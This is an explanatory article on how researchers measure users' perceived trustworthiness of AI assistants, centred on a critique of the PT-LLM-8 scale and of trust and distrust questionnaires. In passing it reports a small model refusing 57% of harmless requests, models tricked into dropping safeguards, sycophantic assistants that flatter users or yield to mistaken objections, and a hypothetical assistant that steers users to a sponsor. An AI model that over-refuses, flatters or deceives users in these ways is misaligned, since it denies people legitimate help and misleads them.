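# Measuring users' perceived trustworthiness of AI assistants

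## What is being measured when users rate an AI assistant's trustworthiness?

Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement of the qualities that would make someone or something deserve trust. Management scholars and psychologists first studied it between people, and engineers later applied it to autopilots and factory controls. Researchers now apply it to AI assistants, which are conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text. Researchers usually measure perceived trustworthiness with a questionnaire that asks respondents to rate how truthful, safe, fair, private or transparent they find an assistant. They often add up the answers into one score, as they do with the eight-item PT-LLM-8 scale of 2025.

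Users' ratings of an AI assistant's trustworthiness are direct evidence only of what they believe about it, which is its perceived trustworthiness. Suppose a bookkeeper who uses an assistant for tax questions gives it six out of seven on every statement. Her ratings record her beliefs, for example that its answers are correct and that her clients' figures stay private. Trust is her willingness to depend on the assistant when she has something to lose, for instance to use its answer in a client's return when any penalty would fall on her. Reliance is her behaviour, such as pasting in the figures and filing the result. Actual trustworthiness is the set of qualities that the assistant and its developer really have, whatever she believes about them.

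Much of the literature blurs these distinctions. The word "trustworthiness" is used for both a property of a system and somebody's perception of that property, as Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, separate the two and describe how they are connected. Nobody can observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from cues, not all of them informative, such as a published accuracy figure, the look of the interface or a colleague's recommendation.

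### How belief, trust, reliance and fact come apart

If a developer gave the bookkeeper's assistant a warmer, more human voice, her ratings might well rise even though its tax answers were no better. Schlicker and colleagues give humanlike design as an example of a cue that sways users although any system could have it, capable or not. Her rating can also stay the same when the assistant gets worse. If the company starts keeping conversations for longer and she never reads the notice, she has less privacy but still rates the assistant a six.

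Actual trustworthiness also depends partly on who relies on the system. In an example from the same paper, a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice who does worse alone, while an expert may want 95%. Two people may both require 90% accuracy, but software that classifies melanoma with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin would meet that standard only for the person with light skin. An average rating from a mixed group of users therefore can't be checked against a single level of actual trustworthiness.

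People who hold the same beliefs about an assistant can differ in how far they trust it. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about trust between people at work, attributes part of such differences to propensity to trust. This is a person's fairly stable readiness to trust others, including new acquaintances. The bookkeeper's colleague might agree with all her ratings and still refuse to send off a return without checking it.

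Trust also does not always lead to reliance. Mayer and colleagues propose that people act on their trust only if it outweighs the risk they see in the situation, so the bookkeeper could trust the assistant a good deal and still do her largest client's return by hand. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automated machinery, note that an operator may trust the automation but lack the time to switch it on. People also rely on things they do not trust, sometimes because of a deadline. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who appears to trust a co-worker but in fact distrusts them and cooperates because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal.

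Researchers have found similar gaps between trust and reliance among LLM users. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed low trust in AI answers but relied on them heavily. They trusted human experts but relied on them little, in part because of social barriers. These interviews cannot establish how common the pattern is. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in an LLM's answers about scholarly papers to evidence. The 26 participants reported less trust in the LLM than they did with a baseline interface, by a little under half a standard deviation, but their reliance did not change significantly. A study this small could miss a modest change in behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of a gap than it appears.

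Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, separated reliance from actual trustworthiness in an experiment. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an LLM and could then change their answers. In the first four conversations the LLM argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, and the fifth tested whether participants would follow it. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, and Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. They had chosen questions that people find hard. Students in a preliminary test with two options per question scored 47%,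 about what guessing would give, so participants had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the advice.

### What trust rests on: two models

Most work on trust in AI draws on one or both of two older models. Mayer and colleagues define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. They trace this willingness to three perceived qualities of the other party. *Ability* is the set of skills that gives the party influence in a particular domain. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any selfish motive. *Integrity* is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable.

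Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately. A junior employee may consider a mentor knowledgeable and honest but still hesitate to confess a mistake because they sense no particular goodwill. Ability also depends on the task. Someone whose colleagues trust them with technical analysis may be a poor choice for a first meeting with an important customer, so Mayer and colleagues consider the question "do you trust them?" incomplete unless it specifies what for. If a survey item doesn't name a task, each respondent has to supply one, so a bookkeeper may rate an AI assistant on tax work while a student rates it on essays.

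Lee and See adapted the scheme to machines. *Performance* covers what the automation does, including its reliability and ability to achieve the user's goals. *Process* covers how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* covers why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. The three correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence.

The two models define trust differently. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. They place it in a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The 1995 definition centres on willingness, which is an intention and so comes one step later in the chain. Lee and See object to treating trust as an intention because workload and self-confidence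 also affect what people intend and do, and a researcher could mistake their effects for those of trust. The dispute matters for the wording of questionnaires, because a respondent may without contradiction agree with a statement of belief, such as "The assistant gives correct answers", and reject a statement of willingness, such as "I would act on its answer without checking".

Lee and See acknowledge that either model is difficult to apply to software, because goodwill is central to trust between people and automation has no intentions. They answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, though they expect people to attribute motives to the machine itself as it takes on human features such as speech. Some researchers would rather not apply the idea of goodwill to software. One work covered in *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues,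 2025) warns that talk of benevolence in information technology risks humanising it. In a questionnaire, one respondent may rate an item such as "the assistant has my interests at heart" based on their opinion of the company, while another rates it based on their impression of the chatbot's manner.

### Where truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy and transparency fit

Questionnaires about AI assistants tend to name qualities from AI ethics, and these do not map neatly onto either trio.

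| Quality | Among ability, benevolence and integrity | Among performance, process and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Ability for mistakes, benevolence or integrity for deceit | Performance for mistakes, purpose for deceit |
| Safety | No clear place | No clear place |
| Fairness | Integrity | Process, loosely |
| Privacy | Integrity, as discreetness | Process, as confidentiality |
| Transparency | Benevolence or integrity, as openness | Process, as openness |

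Safety fits these categories least well. Both papers include a table of the grounds for trust that earlier writers had proposed, and neither table lists safety. Some of safety is plainly ability, such as recognising a dangerous combination of drugs. Some of it resembles benevolence, but benevolence here means goodwill towards the person who trusts. An assistant that refuses to explain how to build a weapon protects other people by denying that person what she asked for. Two respondents who both rate safety at six may therefore be rating quite different things.

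An assistant may give a wrong tax deadline because it lacks ability or because its design steers users towards a sponsor's product. Lee and See classify the motive to lie under purpose, separately from competence. A single item on truthfulness cannot show whether a respondent doubts the assistant's competence or its purpose.

Fairness fits well under integrity, which for Mayer and colleagues includes a sense of justice. It fits less well under process, which concerns whether the algorithms serve the user's goals, because a program that sorts job applications could serve an employer's goals perfectly and still treat the applicants unfairly. Privacy fits in both models, but a privacy rating could concern either the assistant or its developer. An assistant may never repeat a secret in conversation while its developer stores every word. Mayer and colleagues criticized earlier research for leaving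 unclear which party people were trusting, and a privacy item about "the assistant" can cause the same confusion.

Transparency fits best under process, since people tend to trust automation when they understand how it works. Mayer and colleagues divide openness between integrity (openness with everyone) and benevolence (openness with the trusting person). Transparency fits awkwardly in any such list because it is largely a means of judging the other qualities. For example, a developer that publishes poor test results is being transparent, but the results give users a reason to trust its assistant less.

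### Why researchers use questionnaires, and what they disagree about

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Ueno and colleagues that 89% of publications measure trust in AI by questionnaire. Questionnaires are common largely because of how trust is defined. If trust is an attitude, a study that records only behaviour measures reliance, and researchers have to ask people what they think to measure trust. Mayer and colleagues (1995), who called trust the hardest part of their model to measure, also saw a need for surveys or similar methods to measure willingness separately from action.

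Records of real use do not replace users' ratings. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that conversation logs preserve what users typed next but reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions. In some fields, behaviour is also hard to score. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) notes that people who look up health information seldom know enough medicine to verify an answer, and that the decision that matters may be whether to ask an LLM at all. Interviews and open-ended questions can also reveal beliefs, but they make it harder to compare large groups.

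Researchers agree on the method but often disagree about what they are measuring. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues collected 2,006 publications on trust or ethics in LLMs and generative AI, read by hand the 68 whose abstracts contained a form of the word "trust", and extracted 18 definitions of trust or trustworthiness. Those 18 include four that the reviewers inferred from papers with no explicit definition, and one entry that records an author's objection to the term. A third of the 18 build on the 1995 model, the most popular one, which has no single place for transparency. Yet transparency was the term the reviewers most often found associated with trustworthiness, with 12 mentions, ahead of explainability and reliability (nine each), privacy (six) and fairness (five).

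### How answers become a measurement

Each statement that respondents rate is an *item*. Imagine a questionnaire with four of them:

- The assistant's facts are correct.
- Its answers hold up when I check them.
- It keeps what I tell it confidential.
- Its maker does not misuse my data.

Several hundred people rate each item from one to seven, and a researcher calculates the correlation between each pair of items. The correlation is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For example, the two accuracy items might correlate at 0.64, as might the two privacy items, while each accuracy item correlates with each privacy item at 0.32.

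A *factor* is an unobserved variable that researchers infer to explain a pattern of correlations like this one. Two factors explain the pattern here, and most people would label them belief in accuracy and belief in privacy. These labels are an interpretation, because the calculation only groups the items. A *loading* is the strength of the link between an item and a factor. In this simple model, the correlation between two items of the same factor is the product of their loadings. All four loadings here are 0.8, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For items of different factors, that product is also multiplied by the correlation between the factors, which must be 0.5 to give 0.32. People who think the assistant is accurate therefore also tend to think it protects their privacy, with many exceptions.

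*Internal consistency* is the degree to which all the items vary together. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which for items with equally spread ratings is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r their average correlation. The six pairs above average 0.43, so alpha is 0.75, and many researchers accept anything over 0.7. They could report a consistent scale and add the four ratings into one score, although the items measure two distinct beliefs. Alpha also grows with length. Eight items with the same pattern, four on accuracy and four on privacy, would give 0.87, and the two beliefs would be no closer than before.

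A scale has *validity* if it measures what its makers intend, which consistency alone cannot establish. Suppose respondents don't know what happens to their data or whether the assistant's facts are right, and rate all four items by how polite and fluent it seems. Their ratings would correlate even more strongly and alpha would rise, but the scale would be measuring perceived politeness and fluency.

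To test validity, researchers need more than Cronbach's alpha. They check whether the items form the factors that theory predicts, whether scores correlate with measures of related things, and whether measures meant to capture different things really do so (discriminant validity). Scharowski and colleagues also tested a widely used trust scale experimentally. They had 1,485 participants watch interactions with trustworthy or untrustworthy AI, since a sound scale ought to yield higher trust scores for the trustworthy kind. Few scales are tested this thoroughly. Many researchers take a questionnaire written for other technology and replace "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". By one estimate that Scharowski and colleagues quote, more than half of publications make such changes, and researchers rarely retest the scale afterwards.

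## How is a questionnaire covering all these qualities built?

PT-LLM-8 is a good example to follow from start to finish because its makers explain most of their choices and publish figures for every item. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues released it in a 2025 preprint, *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*. They thought earlier questionnaires measured trust, and they found none that measured the perceived trustworthiness of LLMs. They wanted a short one that researchers, companies and policymakers could all use.

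### A list of qualities made for testing models

The team took its list of qualities from a framework for testing the models themselves, rather than beginning by asking users what makes an assistant trustworthy. *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 600 papers from the previous five years and arrived at eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. Its benchmark, a standard set of tests for models, covers the first six and draws on more than 30 datasets. It leaves out transparency and accountability as too difficult to test. The truthfulness tests check, among other things, whether a model invents facts and whether it corrects a false claim in the user's question. One fairness test looks at the salaries a model assigns to people of different sexes and races.

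They tested 16 models, including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, and the results are now out of date. Closed models generally did better than those anyone could download, although Llama 2 beat the closed models on many tasks. GPT-4 was the best at recognising stereotypes but got only 65% right. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 57% of harmless requests.

Many of the same researchers have since built a successor, *TrustGen* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 39 models, including image generators, and continually generates new test cases so that the benchmark does not become outdated. In a longer version of the work, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), 19 language models averaged between 75 and 83 out of 100, and the best downloadable models scored very close to the best closed ones. The successor scores language models on the old benchmark's six qualities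 and a seventh, the risks of advanced AI.

The age of the test results matters little for PT-LLM-8 because it borrows only the list of dimensions, not the scores. The origin of the list matters more, because the list came from papers about systems and Sun and colleagues deliberately left usefulness out of it. The list also omits goodwill, which the 1995 model of trust calls benevolence, so PT-LLM-8 has no item on whether the assistant, or the company behind it, has the user's interests at heart.

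### From eight dimensions to eight statements

Yankouskaya and colleagues wrote one item for each dimension. Every item begins "I trust my primary LLM will", meaning the LLM the respondent uses most. They asked about this LLM rather than LLMs in general because people know their own assistant best and should judge it more accurately. The items describe what the user receives, such as accurate information or fair responses, rather than how the model works internally.

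Using one item per dimension keeps the questionnaire short but leaves out a good deal. To test safety, Sun and colleagues tried to trick models into dropping their safeguards, measured how toxic the resulting output was, checked whether the models would assist with misuse, and counted refusals of harmless requests. The safety item in PT-LLM-8 covers only whether the LLM will avoid generating harmful or dangerous content. A model that refused 57% of harmless requests could score 10 on that item, even though Sun and colleagues counted such refusals against a model.

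A single item also makes it hard to separate a respondent's opinion from a passing mood or a misreading. Yankouskaya and colleagues make this point to argue for adding the ratings up, since random errors partly cancel out in a sum. But fairness and privacy are each measured by only one rating, so a score for either quality alone doesn't get this benefit.

Respondents answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The team expected an eleven-point scale to capture finer differences than a shorter one, and noted that surveys of trust and satisfaction often use this format. They also wanted a true zero so that nobody would mistake a low score for a neutral one.

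The case for so many options is weaker than it looks. One work they cite in support, *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree–Disagree Scales* (Revilla, Saris and Krosnick, 2014), recommends something else. In its four experiments, agree–disagree questions with five options produced better data than those with seven or 11. In *Strongly agree* (2019), a University at Buffalo report on research into response options, the researcher Simms similarly says that going beyond six options adds no real precision, because people cannot distinguish their own views so finely. Other studies have reached different conclusions, and the best number probably depends on the survey's purpose.

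The 2014 advice applies to only one of the two versions of the PT-LLM-8 instructions. According to the method section, participants first saw the question "To what extent do you trust your primary LLM?", which is not an agree–disagree question. In the ready-to-use version in the appendix, however, respondents indicate how much they "agree or disagree" with each statement. That version has the known weaknesses of agree–disagree questions, including the tendency of some people to agree with whatever they read. All eight items describe something good, so people with that tendency will get a high total whatever they think of the assistant.

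Experts read the draft items for clarity, relevance and fit with the idea of perceived trustworthiness, and Yankouskaya and colleagues revised the wording in response. They also ran a pilot study in late March 2025 to check whether people understood the questionnaire. They do not report how many experts took part or what changed as a result.

### Why compliance with laws replaced machine ethics

Yankouskaya and colleagues replaced machine ethics, one of the eight dimensions. Sun and colleagues had divided it into implicit ethics (how a model judges moral situations), explicit ethics (how it should act in them) and awareness, which includes recognising human emotions and understanding its own abilities. Yankouskaya and colleagues considered this too diffuse and better suited to testing models than to asking users, and concluded that no wording would let respondents judge it reliably. They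 also argue that most users do not expect an LLM to be a moral agent, and look instead for assurance that it operates within legitimate limits. They therefore replaced machine ethics with an item asking respondents whether the LLM's responses will comply with relevant laws and regulations.

Sun and colleagues think it is nearly infeasible to define machine ethics for LLMs, but legality is a different and narrower quality. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he should stop speaking to his sister, and it flatters him into a quarrel he later regrets. The assistant has broken no law, so he could give it a 10 for compliance and still think it behaved badly. Sun and colleagues also discuss regulations and laws, but they do so separately from their eight dimensions and focus on how governments regulate LLMs.

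Other researchers handle the problem differently. Huang and colleagues still score models on machine ethics in *TrustGen*, and the guidelines in the longer version separate legal compliance from ethical responsibility. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that cites the original eight dimensions, places machine ethics mainly under behavioural safety and value alignment.

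Yankouskaya and colleagues defend the new legality item by noting that it correlates at 0.74 with the sum of the other seven and that dropping it would lower the scale's internal consistency. These figures show that people who rate an assistant highly on the other qualities also tend to rate it highly on legality, but they are not evidence that users treat legality as a stand-in for ethics. To test that, the team would have had to ask the same people about both. The scale therefore covers ethics only to the extent that respondents consider it when they rate fairness, harm and legality.

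### Who answered, and what they scored

Between late March and early August 2025, the team recruited 966 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to be adults who lived in the United Kingdom and identified as British. The team then removed 55 people whose answers were incomplete or who did not meet the basic requirements, 34 who neither used their primary LLM almost daily nor relied on it significantly, and 125 who failed attention checks (questions that catch people who are not reading). The remaining 752 respondents had an average age of 29, and about half were women.

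All the respondents already used an assistant regularly, so the sample excludes people who, for example, gave up on ChatGPT after catching it inventing a source. The average ratings therefore describe committed, mostly young British users in mid-2025, and are probably higher than a survey of the general public would have produced. The table gives each item's mean rating and standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread.

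| Quality | What the respondent trusts the LLM to do | Mean (0–10) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Give accurate, reliable information | 7.07 | 1.84 |
| Privacy | Keep the user's personal data secure and confidential | 5.93 | 2.68 |
| Fairness | Respond fairly and without bias | 6.78 | 2.35 |
| Safety | Avoid harmful or dangerous content | 7.50 | 2.16 |
| Robustness | Perform well across topics and situations | 7.95 | 1.72 |
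| Transparency | Explain clearly how it generates its responses | 7.30 | 2.10 |
| Accountability | Use feedback to address errors and biases | 7.22 | 2.20 |
| Laws and regulations | Give responses that comply with them | 7.65 | 2.02 |

Privacy has the lowest mean and the widest spread, and performance across topics has the highest mean and the narrowest spread. With 752 respondents, the standard error of each mean is about 0.1 or less, so sampling error does not explain the two-point gap between them. The gap is harder to interpret because some items set higher standards than others. A user can agree that an assistant performs well across topics while remembering several mistakes. "Securely and confidentially" is a stricter standard, since a single leak may be enough to disappoint.

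Suppose the bookkeeper who uses an assistant for tax questions fills in the questionnaire. She gives the assistant 8 for accuracy, 4 for privacy, 6 for fairness, 8 for safety, 9 for performance across topics, 7 for explanations, 7 for its use of feedback and 8 for legality. Her total score is the unweighted sum, 57 out of 80. The scoring instructions set no threshold above which a user counts as finding an assistant trustworthy, so her score can only be judged as high or low by comparing it with other people's. The eight means in the table add up to 57.4, so she is very close to average for this sample.

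The spreads in the table and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 imply that the totals have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so a respondent with 70 is roughly one standard deviation above the average. The random error in one person's total is usually estimated as the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of one minus alpha, which here is 13 × √0.10, or about four points. If the bookkeeper scored 57 this week and 60 next week, her opinion might not have changed.

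Yankouskaya and colleagues recommend the total as the main result because, in their factor analysis, ratings of all eight items largely reflect a single factor. They suggest using individual ratings as a supplement, with caution.

### What high scorers have in common

A scale should relate sensibly to other measures, so the team also measured respondents' self-esteem, self-efficacy (confidence that they can succeed at what they attempt) and five broad personality traits. They then ran a regression, which estimates how the total changes with each variable when the others are held constant. Together, the seven variables explained about 10% of the variance in totals between respondents. Each extra point of self-efficacy, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with about 1.2 more points on PT-LLM-8. Agreeable and conscientious people also gave higher ratings, and extraverts gave slightly lower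 ones. Self-esteem, neuroticism and openness had no clear link with the total.

The discussion section contradicts these results on self-efficacy. Yankouskaya and colleagues first correctly list it among the variables associated with higher scores, but later in the section they describe a "lack of association" and explain why confidence in oneself should not matter when people judge a machine. The results table shows a clear positive association, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 1.8 points. The table is more reliable on this point than the later explanation.

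Before presenting the results, the team said it expected a positive link for every variable except neuroticism, for which it expected none. Four of the seven expectations held. Yankouskaya and colleagues take the successes as a sign that the scale captures something like trust between people, and the failures as a sign that judging a machine is different. On that reasoning, hardly any pattern of results could have counted against the scale. The personality questionnaire may also explain some of the failures. It had only two items per trait, and the internal consistency of the openness items was just 0.45, so the study could easily have missed a real link with openness.

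A second regression explained more of the variance, about 24%. It used four variables: how much the LLM helps in the respondent's personal life, how much it helps at work, how competent the respondent feels using it, and how often they use it. One extra point on either helpfulness rating or on competence was associated with 1.3 to 1.5 more points on PT-LLM-8. Frequency of use had no clear independent link to the score. Yankouskaya and colleagues infer that exposure alone does little to raise perceived trustworthiness, and they advise developers to help users become more skilled.

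The sampling weakens the inference about exposure. The researchers excluded people who neither used an LLM often nor relied on it, so frequency of use varied less in the sample than among the public, and any link would have been harder to detect. The advice to developers depends on a direction of cause that the survey cannot establish. Skill and good experiences may well raise a user's opinion of an assistant, but a user who already thinks highly of it will also give it more to do, get more help from it and become better at using it. Respondents also rated usefulness and trustworthiness in the same survey on similar scales, so people who give high ratings freely would strengthen the correlation between the two.

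The same caution applies to a result about voice. The 90 respondents who spoke to their LLM, with or without typing as well, scored about eight points higher than those who only typed, a difference of more than half a standard deviation. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that spoken conversation feels more responsive, which makes the assistant seem more reliable. It is just as possible that people talk aloud to an assistant only once they are fairly comfortable with it. An experiment that randomly assigned people to voice or text could separate the two explanations.

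These correlations are reasonable evidence that total scores are more than noise and go with a favourable experience of the assistant, but much weaker evidence that the scale measures perceived trustworthiness in particular. A questionnaire about satisfaction or enthusiasm for technology might well have produced a similar pattern. Giving the same respondents an established trust scale, or recording whether they acted on their assistant's answers, would have been more informative. The team reports neither, though it recommends that future studies add measures of behaviour.

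### Does the wording fit what the scale claims to measure?

The opening words of the items raise the same doubt. Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that trust and perceived trustworthiness need different measures, but they ask respondents how much they trust their primary LLM and then present eight statements that all begin with "I trust".

This wording can fairly be defended, because in everyday English "I trust the train will be on time" expresses an expectation, and the speaker need not have staked anything on it. Each item also names a definite quality. The team says it asks "to what extent" because the phrase encourages people to see trust as a matter of degree. That justifies asking about extent, but a question such as "How securely does your primary LLM handle your data?" would also ask about extent, without mentioning trust.

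The wording matters most for people whose beliefs about the assistant don't match their willingness to trust it. The bookkeeper could reasonably answer 8 when asked whether her clients' figures stay confidential and 4 when asked whether she trusts the assistant with them. The result for agreeableness gives some reason to worry, because one of the two statements used to measure that trait is "is generally trusting". People who are ready to trust anyone may score high on PT-LLM-8 partly for that reason, whatever they think of the assistant's qualities. The team could easily test this by giving half of a new sample the same items without the words "I trust". If the two halves gave the same ratings, the objection would be much weaker.

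Seven of the eight items also join two ideas with "and" or "or". The team aimed for direct wording with a parallel structure. The pairing does little harm when the two ideas are close, as with laws and regulations, but it is more of a problem in the privacy item, which pairs security with confidentiality. Security is largely about keeping outsiders away from the data, while confidentiality also covers what the company does with it. A user who thinks the company has excellent defences against hackers but lets its own staff read conversations has no good answer. Accuracy and reliability can also differ, for instance in an assistant that is usually right but gives a different answer when the user repeats the question.

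Some items differ from the dimensions they are based on. For robustness, Sun and colleagues tested whether a model copes with typing errors and unfamiliar kinds of input. The corresponding item in PT-LLM-8 asks whether the LLM performs well across topics and situations, which is close to the general usefulness that Sun and colleagues had set aside. This item's mean, the highest in the table, may therefore reflect how useful people find their assistant. For privacy, Sun and colleagues tested whether models respect norms about personal information and whether they reveal private details from a collection of real emails. The privacy item concerns the user's own data. The transparency item asks about clear explanations of how responses come about, which an assistant could offer even if its developer published nothing about how it trained the model.

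The accountability item in PT-LLM-8 differs most from its original definition. Sun and colleagues define accountability as an obligation to inform an authority about one's conduct and to justify it, whereas respondents rate whether the LLM will use their feedback to address errors and biases effectively. Yankouskaya and colleagues intend the item to capture whether users believe that developers take responsibility for errors. They draw on psychological research in which people trust those who are answerable for what they do, and in which an apology, an explanation or a remedy can restore trust after a failure. Acting on feedback is a kind of remedy, so the item has some basis in that research.

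The item does not mention developers, though, and many respondents will probably think of an ordinary conversation in which they point out a mistake and the assistant apologises and corrects it. No one at the company has to answer for anything in such an exchange. An assistant that gave way to every objection, including mistaken ones, might score well on this item, although Sun and colleagues treat such sycophancy as a failure of truthfulness. A statement such as "The company behind my primary LLM would answer for harm that it caused" would be closer to their definition, but most users would have little experience to base a rating on.

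## How do other questionnaires divide trust in AI?

PT-LLM-8 covers eight qualities, but its developers recommend reporting a single total score. Other researchers report two or more scores, and they disagree about how to divide trust. The most widely used questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated machinery. Some of its items express trust and others express distrust. McGrath and colleagues (2025) cut the scale to three items in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*.

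Newer scales divide trust in other ways. The Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI) separates feelings about LLMs from judgements of their competence (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*). The Human–AI Trust Scale (HAITS) adds goodwill and risk to these two (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*). The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust separates trust in a robot's performance from trust in its morals (Ullman and Malle, 2019, *MDMT*). TAIGHA measures trust and distrust in a single piece of AI-generated medical advice (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026, *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*).

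| Scale | Items | Factors | People in the main tests | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | 12 | Trust; distrust | 1,485 in the US | A chatbot and a car in videos |
| Its short form | 3 | Trust | 182 and 180 in the US | An AI assistant in a written scenario |
| TILLMI | 6 | Closeness; reliance | 1,000 in the US, of whom 521 had used LLMs | LLMs in general |
| HAITS | 22 | Affective trust; competence trust; benevolence and integrity; perceived risk | 1,546 and 1,426 in China and the US | Generative AI in general |
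| MDMT, first version | 16 | Performance trust; moral trust | 798 | A robot |
| TAIGHA | 10 | Trust; distrust | 385 in the UK | One piece of health advice |

### Is distrust more than a lack of trust?

Five of the 12 items in the Jian scale are unfavourable, such as "The AI is deceptive" and "I am wary of the AI" (the original wording is "the system"). The other seven are favourable and cover confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity. In the original data the two sets correlated at about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the low end of trust. On that view, a researcher can reverse the unfavourable ratings, so that a two out of seven becomes a six, and average all 12.

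If distrust is a separate attitude from trust, people with different attitudes can get the same average score. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who has never used a chatbot and so has no grounds to trust or distrust it. That person could get the same middling average as an experienced user who trusts the chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the two views in an experiment with 1,485 people. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and filled in the scale after each. One of the two systems behaved well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, saying for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crosswalk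 and did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian.

On the seven-point scale, the good chatbot averaged 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, while the bad one averaged 2.00 and 4.81. Ratings of the two cars differed almost as much. These differences are large, but the test was easy. A chatbot that mixes up 50 and 5,000 is plainly incompetent, and no video showed an AI that was competent but dishonest or careless with data.

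The team then used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers decide in advance which items belong to which factor and check how well that model reproduces the correlations in the data. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect fit and by a common convention should reach at least 0.95. It was 0.887 for a model with a single factor and 0.952 for a model with separate factors for trust and distrust. Another index, which the team wanted to be below 0.06, improved from 0.157 to 0.103 but remained poor. Two factors therefore describe the answers better than one, though not especially well. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust as separate scores.

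An earlier version of the study, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), shows that the details of the two-factor model are unsettled. The team dropped "I am wary of the AI", which loaded about equally on both factors, and "I am familiar with the AI", which had little in common with the other items. Even without these two items, the model fitted reasonably well only for the bad chatbot when the team analysed the four videos separately. The published paper keeps all 12 items.

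In the earlier analysis, trust and distrust correlated at −0.67, well short of −0.95. Much of that correlation came from the difference between the good and bad videos, which shifted both scores. Judging from the means and standard deviations, the correlation was only about −0.4 among people who watched the same video. Among viewers of the good chatbot, those who trusted it more distrusted it only somewhat less on average.

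The wording of the items could also produce this result, which otherwise looks like good evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Every trust item is favourable and every distrust item is unfavourable, so the study cannot separate the effect of what an item is about from the effect of how it is phrased. If some respondents tend to choose high numbers whatever the statement, their trust and distrust scores will both rise, and the two will look less opposed than they are.

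Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that mixed wording has distorted the factors of questionnaires about usability and website design. They defend the two factors using theory and the factors' correlations with emotions. In the earlier version, positive emotions correlated at 0.40 with trust but only −0.14 with distrust, and negative emotions correlated at 0.46 with distrust but −0.32 with trust. This fits the theory that the two attitudes go with different emotions. However, a habit of choosing high numbers would produce the same pattern, because it strengthens positive correlations and weakens negative ones.

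McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, in two studies of 270 people each, and could not rule out that the reverse-scored items contributed to this result. They still used a single score and considered the scale fit to measure trust, because its 12 items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. That argument is weak, since alpha can be high even when the items measure two distinct beliefs.

Newer scales have the same problem. TAIGHA measures trust with five favourable items and distrust with five unfavourable ones. Kopka and colleagues found that two factors fitted better than one, but the factors correlated at −0.84, so most people who scored high on one scored low on the other. In HAITS, four of the five items on perceived risk come from the Jian scale, and Sun, Liu and colleagues interpret that factor as distrust. When they sorted respondents into six groups with similar answers, one group,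 3.7% of the sample, gave high ratings for both trust and risk. People in this group may like AI and know its dangers, or they may tend to agree with items regardless of content.

Researchers could test whether the factors reflect the items' content or their wording by including both favourable and unfavourable items on each topic. For example, "The AI is unreliable" is an unfavourable item about competence, and "The AI is open about its aims" is a favourable item about deceit. If ratings of "unreliable" grouped with ratings of "reliable", content would explain the factors. If they grouped with ratings of "deceptive" instead, wording would be the more likely explanation. Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to report two scores, because readers cannot recover them from a total.

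### Thought and feeling

De Duro and colleagues took their division of trust from research on co-workers. In 1995, Daniel McAllister distinguished cognitive trust, which is based on judgements of someone's competence and reliability, from affective trust, which is based on an emotional bond. De Duro's team wrote eight items about LLMs, four for each kind of trust.

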